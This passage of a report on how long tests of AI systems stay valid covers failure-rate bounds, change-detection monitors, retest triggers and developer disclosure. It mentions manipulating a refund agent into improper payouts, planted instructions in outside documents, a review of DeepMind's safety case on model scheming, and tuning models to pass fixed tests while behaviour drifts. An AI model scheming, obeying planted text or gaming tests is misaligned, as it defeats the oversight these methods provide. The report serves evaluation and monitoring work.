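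Mayoral-Vilches applies this reasoning to the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027. Depending on its risk assessment, a manufacturer must ensure that a product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, then handle new ones and supply updates for a stated support period. The formal assessment happens once, when the product goes on sale, and needs repeating only after a substantial modification.

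The argument runs as follows:

1. The assessment covers the flaws that people know about on the day the product goes on sale.
2. That is useful only if finding the remaining flaws is slow and expensive.
3. AI agents can now search for flaws cheaply, at around $100 an attempt.
4. An attacker may therefore find a serious flaw the following week, although nobody has touched the product.
5. The certificate remains in force, but it no longer tells a buyer much about how hard the product is to attack.

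The main evidence on speed is a set of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of that fall came before capable AI agents existed, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, so AI can't be its only cause. The recent figures may also be too low. If the years refer to when each flaw became public, a flaw from 2025 that someone first exploits in 2027 can't be in the data yet.

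Evidence of the agents' abilities is stronger than some older scores suggest. Mayoral-Vilches cites one test in which they solved only about 20% of 1,507 tasks, but the same work uncovered 34 previously unknown flaws. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one flaw that works. In several of Anthropic's incidents, models broke into real systems through weak passwords and similar mistakes, without finding anything new.

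The argument goes too far when it treats the whole process as broken. The statement that there were no known exploitable flaws on a certain date remains true, and only the conclusion buyers draw from it becomes outdated. The Act also requires manufacturers to keep fixing flaws after the sale, and they can use the same AI tools as the attackers. Mayoral-Vilches claims that running the process more diligently can't fix it, but a new assessment with current tools would provide useful evidence again for a time. The question is then how often to repeat it. He proposes continuous defence by AI agents, which his company, Alias Robotics, develops, so the company has an interest in that conclusion.

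The paper covers AI that attacks other products, not the security of AI systems themselves, but its main point also applies to claims about resisting attack. If customers discover a better way to talk the retailer's agent into improper refunds, the old 60 conversations no longer represent what a determined customer would try, though a test on ordinary delivery questions would still be valid.

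## How could a validity period be calculated?

A tester has to calculate a validity period from probabilities, because an AI system doesn't wear at a steady rate as a boiler does. One calculation estimates how likely the system is to have changed since the test. Another weighs the cost of testing against the harm of missing a change. With the figures available, both usually give a period of weeks or months. If the tester knows how many of the system's outputs a change altered, they can also calculate how much of the old result still holds.

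### The chance that nothing has changed

Suppose changes to a rented model arrive at random, on average λ times a year. A share q of them are material, meaning large enough that the old test no longer supports the claim made from it. The chance of no material change within t years of the test is then

e^(−λqt)

To see why, divide the period into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λqt/n of containing a material change, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λqt/n)^n. This approaches e^(−λqt) as the slices get shorter. Turned round, the formula gives a validity period. If the tester wants the chance of no material change to stay above c, the result lasts for

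t = −ln(c) / (λq)

The hourly tracking by Chauvin and colleagues supplies values for λ. The table treats every change as material, so q is 1.

| Endpoints | Changes a year (λ) | Chance of no change in a year | Time until the chance falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 189 | 0.86 | 42% | 45 days |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 11% | 17 days |
| OpenAI, upper limit | 0.43 | 65% | 89 days |

OpenAI's upper limit comes from its 6.9 endpoint-years without a change. If endpoints change at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing no change in that time is e^(−6.9λ), which falls to 5% when λ reaches 0.43.

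The rates for different parts of a configuration add up. In an invented example, the retailer with the refund agent has 0.4 material changes a year to the model, 2 to the system prompt, 0.6 to the refund tool and 1 to the help-centre articles. The total is 4 a year, and the chance of no material change falls to 90% in less than ten days. But the retailer makes the last three kinds of change itself, so it can retest after each one and use the formula only for model changes, which it can't see. At 0.4 of those a year, the chance of no material change takes 96 days to fall to 90%.

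*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape for confidence in old evidence, and argues that the next test should be scheduled according to the measured rate of decay rather than at fixed intervals. The paper presents the curve as an illustration and concedes that real decay is often sudden and doesn't always go in one direction. A smooth curve can still describe how confident someone should be when they can't see the changes. The retailer's model may change completely on one day in June, but until the retailer finds out, its confidence in the March test should fall a little every day.

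### Where the formula goes wrong

The least certain number is q, because nobody knows what share of the 37 suspected changes would have altered a safety result. If only one in five would have, the average endpoint's validity period would rise from 45 days to 224. Setting q to 1 is cautious, and a tester who wants a longer period should have evidence for a lower value.

Providers also differ, so the average rate may not fit any of them. Suppose half of all endpoints never change and the other half change 1.72 times a year, so the average is still 0.86. After a year, 59% would be unchanged, compared with 42% if all endpoints changed at the average rate. A customer who didn't know which half their endpoint was in would have 47 days before the chance that it was unchanged fell to 90%, which is close to the original answer. A customer who knew their endpoint was in the half that changes would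 have only 22 days.

Changes also seem to cluster. Chauvin and colleagues detected three changes to one model at Nebius, Hermes 4 405B, between August and October 2025. If changes were independent and arrived at the average rate, three or more would occur in about one of every 700 three-month periods, and the whole study covers only about 170 such periods. A recent change may therefore be a sign that more are coming, which the formula does not account for.

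It also treats an old model as no more likely to change than a new one, although providers retire old models on a schedule. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit, and the fourth behaved differently under the same name. The retailer should add any announced retirement date to its calendar. But the notice periods Facchini found ranged from none to six months, so a provider could retire a model during a one-year certificate even if it had not announced the retirement when the certificate began.

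Finally, the formula gives the chance that something has changed, but not how much the result moved. A new model may barely change one score and greatly change another. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* makes the related point that age alone does not justify a general discount for old evidence.

### How much of a result survives a known change

Once the retailer knows that its model has changed, it can run both versions on the same inputs and count how often their outputs differ. Call that share d. If the new version fails on an input, either the old version failed on it as well or the two outputs differ. Therefore

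new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this bound and builds a testing method on it. The bound holds only if the same output on the same input always gets the same score. It also assumes the worst case, in which every changed output is a new failure.

A similar bound covers a change in what customers ask. Let v be the total variation distance between the old and new mix of inputs, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each kind of input's share. If the model stays the same,

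new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + v

because no group of inputs, including the group on which the agent fails, can have grown by more than v. Suppose deliveries fall from 70% of the retailer's conversations to 60%, while returns rise from 25% to 28% and refund disputes from 5% to 12%. Then v is half of 10 + 3 + 7, or 10 percentage points. This invented example assumes that the conversations within each category haven't changed. If the model changes as well, the retailer adds both d and v.

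When the failure rate is small, a bound that adds ten percentage points to it is almost useless. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a bound that multiplies instead. If no kind of input has become more than w times as common, the new rate is at most w times the old one. The paper applies this bound to the share of decisions that an update changes, but the same reasoning works for failures. In the example, refund disputes grew the most, by a factor of 2.4, so a failure rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.24%. The multiplying bound fails when customers start to ask something completely new, because no finite w covers a share that has grown from zero. The adding bound still works, with the share of new questions counted in v.

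### Why claims about rare failures lapse first

If a tester runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For the retailer's 60 clean conversations, the rule gives 5%, slightly below the earlier 6% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

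The limit isn't an estimate of the true rate. Drug regulators also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

Suppose an update changes 2% of the outputs. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. If the old rate had been 10%, the same update would have raised the bound only to 12%. A claim that failures are very rare therefore stops being valid after an update that would hardly affect a claim that they are common.

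To restore the 0.1% limit, the tester has to run about 3,000 tests on the new version without a failure, but can often avoid reviewing every output. If the tester reuses the old inputs and has saved the old outputs, about 60 of the new outputs will differ, and only those need checking. The other 2,940 match outputs that have already passed. This works only if the old verdicts were right and nobody used the test inputs to train or choose the new version.

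Balachandran measured how much checking this avoids by comparing old and new versions of models, mostly small classifiers, on streams of inputs. An audit stopped once the evidence showed that the error rate had risen by less than one percentage point. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no checked answers, because the two versions disagreed so rarely. Where they disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the method typically needed 327 checked answers, compared with 2,906 for checking every input.

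The number of changed outputs is a poor indicator of whether an update is harmful. In one of Balachandran's experiments, drastically compressing a classifier typically changed 15% of its outputs and lowered its accuracy by 14 points. When Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model on medical questions, 9.9% of its answers to questions on other subjects changed, but its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points. The carry-over bound would have allowed the error rate to rise by almost ten points.

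It is even weaker for free text. When Usama and Qadir ran an unchanged model with different requests in the same batch, the substance of 11% to 21% of its open-ended replies changed, so the retailer would get a large d even without an update. The retailer can do better by comparing the agent's actions, such as whether it pays a refund and how much, and ignoring wording. But even on multiple-choice questions, rerunning the same model changed 0.7% to 0.9% of the answers. That much noise would raise a 0.1% limit to at least 0.8%, so very strong claims will usually need fresh tests.

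### Several updates in a row

The allowances for successive updates add up, so if five updates each change 2% of outputs, a limit of 0.1% becomes 10.1%. The true total may be lower, because some later updates may change the same outputs or reverse earlier changes. The retailer can measure the true total by comparing the newest version directly with the one it originally tested, if it saved the old outputs.

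The risk of a wrong verdict also grows with each update. If a tester checks 20 harmful updates, with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each, the chance of passing at least one is 64%. To limit this risk, Balachandran divides a single 5% allowance among all future updates. For example, the first could get a 3% chance of error, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, with later shares shrinking so that the total never exceeds 5%. Later checks therefore need more evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly.

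This limits wrong verdicts, but small losses can still add up when every verdict is correct. Ten updates could each raise the agent's failure rate by almost one percentage point and correctly pass a one-point limit, yet together raise it by nearly ten points. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on the total increase since the version it first approved.

### Choosing an interval by cost

Testing more often costs more but shortens the time that a harmful change goes unnoticed. Let T be the time between tests in years, C the cost of one test, and h the cost of leaving a material change undetected for a year. Here λ counts only material changes, so it corresponds to λq in the earlier formula.

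A test every T years costs C/T a year. Each material change goes undetected for T/2 on average, because it is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests. The total yearly cost is therefore about

C/T + λhT/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + λh/2, is zero. Solving for T gives

T = √(2C / (λh))

In an invented example, a test costs $20,000, material changes occur at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a year of undetected failure costs $1 million. T is then √0.08, or 0.283 years, about 103 days.

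| Test interval | Testing, per year | Undetected changes, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $240,000 | $21,000 | $261,000 |
| 103 days | $71,000 | $71,000 | $141,000 |
| One year | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |

Rough inputs are often good enough. Because of the square root, a tester who overestimates h by a factor of four will test twice as often as necessary, but the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. For the same reason, cutting the price of a test from $20,000 to $5,000 only halves the interval between tests.

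The formula assumes that every test catches the problem and that the retailer fixes it immediately. If each test has an independent chance s of catching a material change, the average time a change goes undetected rises from T/2 to T(1/s − 1/2). If s is one half, the best interval in the example falls from 103 days to about 60. If the test never covers the relevant failure, running it more often won't help. The formula also assumes that material changes are rare compared with tests. It adds up the harm from each change separately, so if the interval is long enough for several material changes, it counts some of the same harm more than once.

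A more serious problem is that the retailer bears the whole cost of a test, but customers bear part of the harm when the agent misstates their rights. If only a quarter of h falls on the retailer, the interval that minimises its own cost is 206 days, twice as long as the one that minimises the total cost to everyone. A regulator setting the interval should use the full harm. The formula is also a poor guide when the harm would be irreversible, because under it any loss is acceptable if preventing it costs more.

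### Monitoring instead of waiting for a date

With a 103-day interval, a change on the second day could go unnoticed for more than three months. The retailer could instead score conversations as they happen and retest when the scores get worse. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general form of this kind of monitor, which recalculates a statistic after every interaction and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes.

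The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* in 1954. It keeps a running score W, starting at zero. After the nth result, xₙ, the score becomes

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)))

Here p₀(xₙ) is the probability of that result in normal operation, and p₁(xₙ) is its probability after the change the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the agent normally gives wrong advice in 2% of conversations and the retailer wants to know if this rises to 6%. A failure then adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, to the score, and a success subtracts 0.04, so about 26 successes cancel one failure. At a 2% failure rate the score keeps falling back to zero, but at 6% it tends to climb.

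Let γ be the average number of conversations between false alarms, and D the average amount that a conversation adds to the score after the change. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions.) As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, the monitor has to collect about ln(γ) of evidence at a rate of D per observation, so the average delay is about

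ln(γ) / D

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM minimizes the worst-case detection delay as false alarms become very rare. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a later proof that CUSUM exactly minimizes Lorden's measure of that delay at any false-alarm rate. Both results assume that the monitor knows the distributions before and after the change.

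For the retailer's pass-or-fail scores, the formula gives these delays:

| Change in failure rate | Delay with a false alarm every 10,000 conversations | Delay with a false alarm every 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 340 conversations | 430 |
| 2% to 3% | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 7,100 | 8,900 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about a quarter to the time needed to detect a change. The size of the change matters far more, since a rise from 2% to 3% takes 12 times as long to detect as a rise from 2% to 6%. Detection can be much faster with richer scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 33 measurements per token to detect when a model starts making things up. It estimates that a perfect detector could find that point in little more than one token, if a false alarm every 100 tokens were acceptable.

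### Checking often without crying wolf

An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps repeating such a test will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model never changes. In simulations by Usama and Qadir, a tester who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five samples wrongly passed 33% of updates that were right at the threshold of 2% changed decisions.

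Tests that stay valid at any stopping time avoid this. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In the same example, the retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies its money by 3 after each failure and by about 0.959 after each success. If the failure rate is still 2%, each bet is fair, because 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 is about 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however often the retailer looks. If it reaches $20, it has good reason to think the failure rate has risen.

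The disadvantage is that the bettor loses money during a long quiet period. If the rate rises to 6% at the start, this bettor reaches $20 after about 110 conversations. If it rises after 1,000 normal conversations, the bettor needs about 820 more to reach $20. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its score fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. Better betting rules reduce the losses during quiet periods by adjusting the stakes as data arrive.

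The freedom to stop testing at any time also requires more data. Without that freedom, a tester needs at least 149 comparisons to show that an update has changed fewer than 2% of decisions, even if no decisions differ. Usama and Qadir report that the minimum rises to 172 with a method that allows continuous checking against a limit fixed in advance, and to 451 with one that lets the tester choose the limit afterwards.

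Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) applied betting tests to AI judges. The judges run on rented models too, so a falling score may reflect a change in the judge rather than the product. Li kept 200 replies with fixed human scores and regularly had the current judge rescore one. Since the replies never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

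When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one set of data, typically after 498 items. It raised false alarms in 3% of runs without a change, compared with 75% for a conventional test repeated at every step. A carefully tuned method related to CUSUM kept false alarms to 8% but detected this change in only 8% of runs. The changes of judge were real, but Li built the streams from existing datasets, and each was only 1,200 items long, so the results don't show how the methods compare over a year of use.

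Monitors can also miss a problem that affects only some customers. In Li's experiments, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Farran's monitor took much longer to detect a change that affected only part of the inputs. The retailer should therefore track refunds separately from delivery questions.

Settings that work for one model may fail for the next. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules tuned on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. After a model update, the retailer may need to recalibrate its monitor before it can take the absence of an alarm as a sign that performance has held. Xie adds that conversations often depend on earlier ones, which simple versions of these methods ignore.

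Monitoring works best for failures that are common and easy to recognise. If the agent's rate of improper refunds rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the retailer would make about 21 improper refunds before the monitor typically raised an alarm. If few customers try to manipulate the agent, ordinary conversations provide little evidence of how it would respond to those who do. Even with a good monitor, the retailer should keep rerunning its scripted attempts to extract large refunds, at an interval based on how much a successful attempt would cost.

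## What should trigger a new test?

The retailer should test its agent again on a set date, after certain changes, or when the agent's measured behaviour crosses a limit, whichever comes first. It needs all three triggers because each misses problems that another can catch. Many changes need only a log entry, some need a regression test, and a few need the whole test again.

### Dates, events and measurements

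| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Retest every three months | Anything that happens between two dates, until the next one |
| Event | Retest when the provider announces a new model | Changes that nobody reports, and changes outside the system, such as a new trick among customers |
| Measurement | Retest when wrong answers rise above 4% | Rare failures, and any failure that nobody measures |

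A date is the only trigger that works when the retailer knows nothing about what has changed, but it can waste money on a test when nothing has. An event helps the retailer decide what to retest, but somebody has to notice it and judge its importance. A measurement can reveal a change whose cause nobody knows, but if it relies on real conversations, some customers will already have had bad answers by the time the change shows up.

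Monitoring also can't show that a safeguard works if no customer happens to test it. Srivastava therefore treats monitoring and scheduled challenges, such as forced failures and drills, as separate activities.

A trigger is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when it goes off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, recommends writing down five things for each monitored condition: the assumption it checks, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. The retailer might write that wrong advice should stay below 4%, that a clerk scores 200 conversations every Monday, and that the head of customer service must order a regression test within two days if the rate reaches 4%.

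The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) already call for an independent assessment at least once a year, and also after significant changes or when new risks emerge. The industry group leaves providers to define a significant change in their own policies, so those policies partly determine when a new assessment is due.

### Whichever comes first

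In R-BED, Srivastava gives each piece of evidence a validity period and a list of the components it depends on. The evidence is due for review when the period ends or a listed component changes, whichever comes first. If the retailer's test of 2 March has a 90-day period, the review is due on 31 May. If the provider replaces the model on 10 April, the review is due that day instead.

What happens next depends on the size of the change and how heavily the evidence relies on the component:

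| Evidence's reliance on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If evidence needs a review, a person confirms that it still holds. If it needs a retest, nobody may use it for new decisions until the test has been run again, but the system can keep operating until a stated deadline. If it is invalid, it no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved. In Srivastava's hypothetical example of a refund agent, a major model change invalidates one of four evidence records, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and does not affect the fourth.

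The rule works only if the list of components is right. If a record lists no components, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, which gives the retailer a good reason to keep a list. An incomplete list is more dangerous than an empty one. If the retailer lists the refund tool but forgets the filter that holds suspicious refunds, a change to the filter won't trigger a review.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effects. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, a case cited in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Anyone who labels a change as a patch should therefore consider its possible effects as well as its size. Srivastava offers the table as a default for organisations to adjust. Nobody has tested whether the method leads to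 better decisions.

### What providers disclose

An event can trigger a new test only if testers learn about it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much of this information is public. They scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts that serve other companies' models. One person assigned the scores and recorded a source for each, then a co-author checked whether the evidence justified them. When every provider scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples.

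The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Most of the companies publish plenty of safety information, but outsiders can't connect it to the model they are using:

| What an outsider can find | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
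| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025. Readers of the report can't tell which snapshot produced its results.

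A model's name and retirement date can also mislead customers. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. A customer who rents a model through a host therefore has to follow the host's notices as well as the developer's.

Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure practices at one point in time, so they can't say how many changes went undisclosed. They suggest that future studies calculate the share of served versions without a changelog entry, the share of retired versions without a retirement notice, and the ratio of actual changes to documented ones. Those studies could start with Chauvin and colleagues' 37 suspected changes. A low disclosure score isn't evidence of misconduct, since a company may keep careful records that it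 doesn't publish.

### Capability, drift and component triggers

Laws and policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how to recognise one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers in place of such words, each with its own duty for the provider:

- A capability trigger applies when scores on a set of benchmarks move beyond a threshold, when refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or when a dangerous ability appears for the first time. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
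- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. For example, it may begin to break a required output format more often. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

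Abraham and Bucknall call the thresholds illustrative and don't attach numbers to them, so a regulator couldn't apply the scheme as written. It makes sense for component changes to carry the lightest duty, since providers make so many of them. But these changes can have serious effects, as Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment with system prompts showed. A provider that only logged such a change would never learn that it had also met the capability trigger. Someone therefore has to run at least a small test after each component change that could plausibly affect safety.

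Providers could also tune a model to do well on the fixed prompts while its behaviour drifts on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than solve it.

### When only the surroundings change

None of those three triggers applies if the system stays the same and its users change. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for certifying robots, argue that drift in the environment should be enough to reopen a certificate. They define compliance as a distance:

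Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here S(t) is the state of the system at time t, and B is the region of states that the certificate covers, including the test environment. The distance is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. In practice, the distance is a set of separate measurements, because nobody can reduce a system's whole state to one number.

If the robot itself has drifted, the operator should restrict it, retest it or withdraw permission to use it. If the environment has drifted, Eide and Holt recommend that the operator recertify the robot for the new conditions or revise the conditions that the certificate covers. Restricting the robot wouldn't solve the problem, because the old baseline no longer describes the place where the robot works. Unlike drift, a sudden move outside the permitted area calls for an immediate safe response.

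The retailer could apply this to its mix of conversations. In the earlier example, refund disputes rose from 5% of conversations to 12% while the agent stayed the same. Suppose its test found wrong advice in 1% of delivery questions, 2% of returns questions and 10% of disputes. The overall rate for the old mix is 1.7%, and for the new mix it is

0.60 × 1% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.12 × 10% ≈ 2.4%

The retailer can work this out without a new test, as long as the conversations within each category haven't changed. If customers begin asking about something the test never covered, the retailer needs new test conversations. Reopening a certificate should therefore start with checking what the old results can still support, and a full retest may not be necessary. Eide and Holt have no data on how well their scheme works, and they leave the thresholds to people who know each kind of robot.

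### What AI developers commit to

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months rather than with every release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose most serious risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic also promises to maintain the safeguards it describes in these reports or to track and report noteworthy changes.

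These commitments use both dates and events as triggers, but mostly for publishing risk analyses. A modest update might not count as "significantly more capable", so the retailer can't rely on new Risk Reports to decide when to retest.

Such judgements can be hard to make in time. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

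Anthropic's earlier rules relied more on fixed intervals. The company once had to repeat its evaluations every three months, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The original policy also mentioned a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

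### Can a new model inherit an old result?

Google DeepMind has used an alert threshold, set below the level of ability it considers dangerous. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below that threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test won't reach the dangerous level. The earlier result in effect applies to those models too.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* questions this assumption. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model was safe enough to use inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The argument relied on tests of the model's stealth and situational awareness, or how well it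 understands its own circumstances.

The reviewers objected that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to improve abilities that the safety case relies on the model not having. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software, or which of Google's employees would use it. Without those details, nobody can say which changes should reopen the safety case. Nor could they tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, so they may have judged it by a standard it wasn't meant to meet.

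METR's measurements suggest how quickly an inherited result could become wrong. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that the length of task that leading models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Over t months it grows by a factor of

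2^(t/3.6)

which is about 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year. Turned round, the formula shows how long a safety margin lasts. If the dangerous level is m times the alert threshold, models on this trend cross the gap in 3.6 × log₂(m) months. A margin of two lasts 3.6 months and a margin of four lasts 7.2, so a six-month interval needs a margin of more than three.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because METR mostly measured software tasks and DeepMind's safety case concerned stealth. An average trend can also hide sudden jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer should therefore test each substantially more capable model before using it, regardless of the date. The trend describes successive new models, so it gives the retailer no reason to think a fixed snapshot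 is becoming more capable.

### Five changes to the refund agent

The retailer's regression test might run its 60 scripted refund conversations and a sample of ordinary ones before and after the change. A full retest would add new attacks, new kinds of question, a test of the check that blocks large refunds, and a review of the scoring rule. Every change goes in the log, with the date, the old and new versions, and the name of whoever made it.

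| Change | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reword the system prompt | Regression test | A short passage can greatly change how the agent uses its tools |
| Staff add a batch of help-centre articles | Log only, unless an article concerns refunds, fraud or customers' rights; then a regression test | Documents on a sensitive topic are the likeliest to affect risky answers |
| The refund limit rises from $200 to $500 | Full retest of refunds before the new limit applies | The agent can do more damage, and the old test used the old limit |
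| The provider offers a new model snapshot | Full retest before switching | The old results describe a different model |
| The retailer opens in a new country | Full test for the new country; log only for existing customers | The test didn't cover the new customers, language or law |

Rerunning 60 conversations after rewording a prompt is stricter than Srivastava's example, in which a small prompt edit affects none of the evidence. But the retailer can do it cheaply, and the experiments on prompts give good reason to. For help-centre articles, the log is enough only if the retailer's own staff wrote them. Documents from outside might contain planted instructions, so they need a regression test too.

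A higher refund limit lowers the failure rate the retailer can tolerate. If each improper refund becomes 2.5 times as large, an acceptable failure rate of 10% has to fall to 4% to keep the expected loss the same. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 75 clean conversations, so 60 aren't enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar distinction for robots, with targeted regression tests for minor changes and possibly a renewed evaluation when a robot gains physical authority or faces new hazards. If the retailer instead lowers the limit to $100, it mainly needs to confirm that the block works at the new amount. Eide and Holt similarly let a system's authority shrink automatically but require a person to approve any expansion.

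Testers also need new attacks for a new snapshot, because the old ones may no longer work on it, as in Mitra's study of Gemma models.

The launch abroad may affect existing customers if staff add the new country's returns policy to the shared system prompt and help centre, because the agent might then quote that country's rules to customers at home. In that case, the retailer should also run its regression test for existing customers. It could avoid this mix-up by giving each country a separate configuration.

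If nothing on this list happens, the retailer should still run the full test about every three months, in line with the 96 and 103 days calculated earlier.

### Would so many triggers be affordable?

Suppose a retailer makes 60 changes a year and its full test costs $20,000. Running the test after every change would cost $1.2 million a year, and the retailer would soon stop testing or stop recording changes. If 40 of the changes need only a log entry, 16 need a $500 regression test and four need the full test, the total falls to $88,000.

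False alarms are another reason people ignore triggers. Suppose a material change occurs in one week out of 50. A weekly monitor catches 90% of these changes but also gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor seems accurate. Eide and Holt recommend quick responses to unreliable triggers. If the retailer follows each alarm with a regression test that is as accurate as the monitor and makes independent errors, 87% of the cases that both checks flag are real. Full retests fall from three or four a year to about one. However, the two checks together miss 19% of material changes, compared with 10% for the monitor alone. For a failure that could do serious harm, the retailer should skip the regression test and restrict the agent immediately.

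Anthropic's move from a three-month interval to a six-month one supports part of the objection, because a rushed test can be worse than a later one. But a longer interval is safer if certain events can still trigger an early test.

### When small changes add up

Small prompt edits, like successive model updates, can add up even if none is large enough to trigger a test. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED doesn't model this accumulation and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change.

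Suppose each prompt edit changes the agent's rate of wrong advice, which starts at 20%, by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The retailer orders a full test if a single edit raises the rate by more than three points. Over 16 independent edits, the chance that any edit triggers a test is about 2%. But the standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 16 edits it is four points. The chance that the rate is then more than three points above where it started is about 23%.

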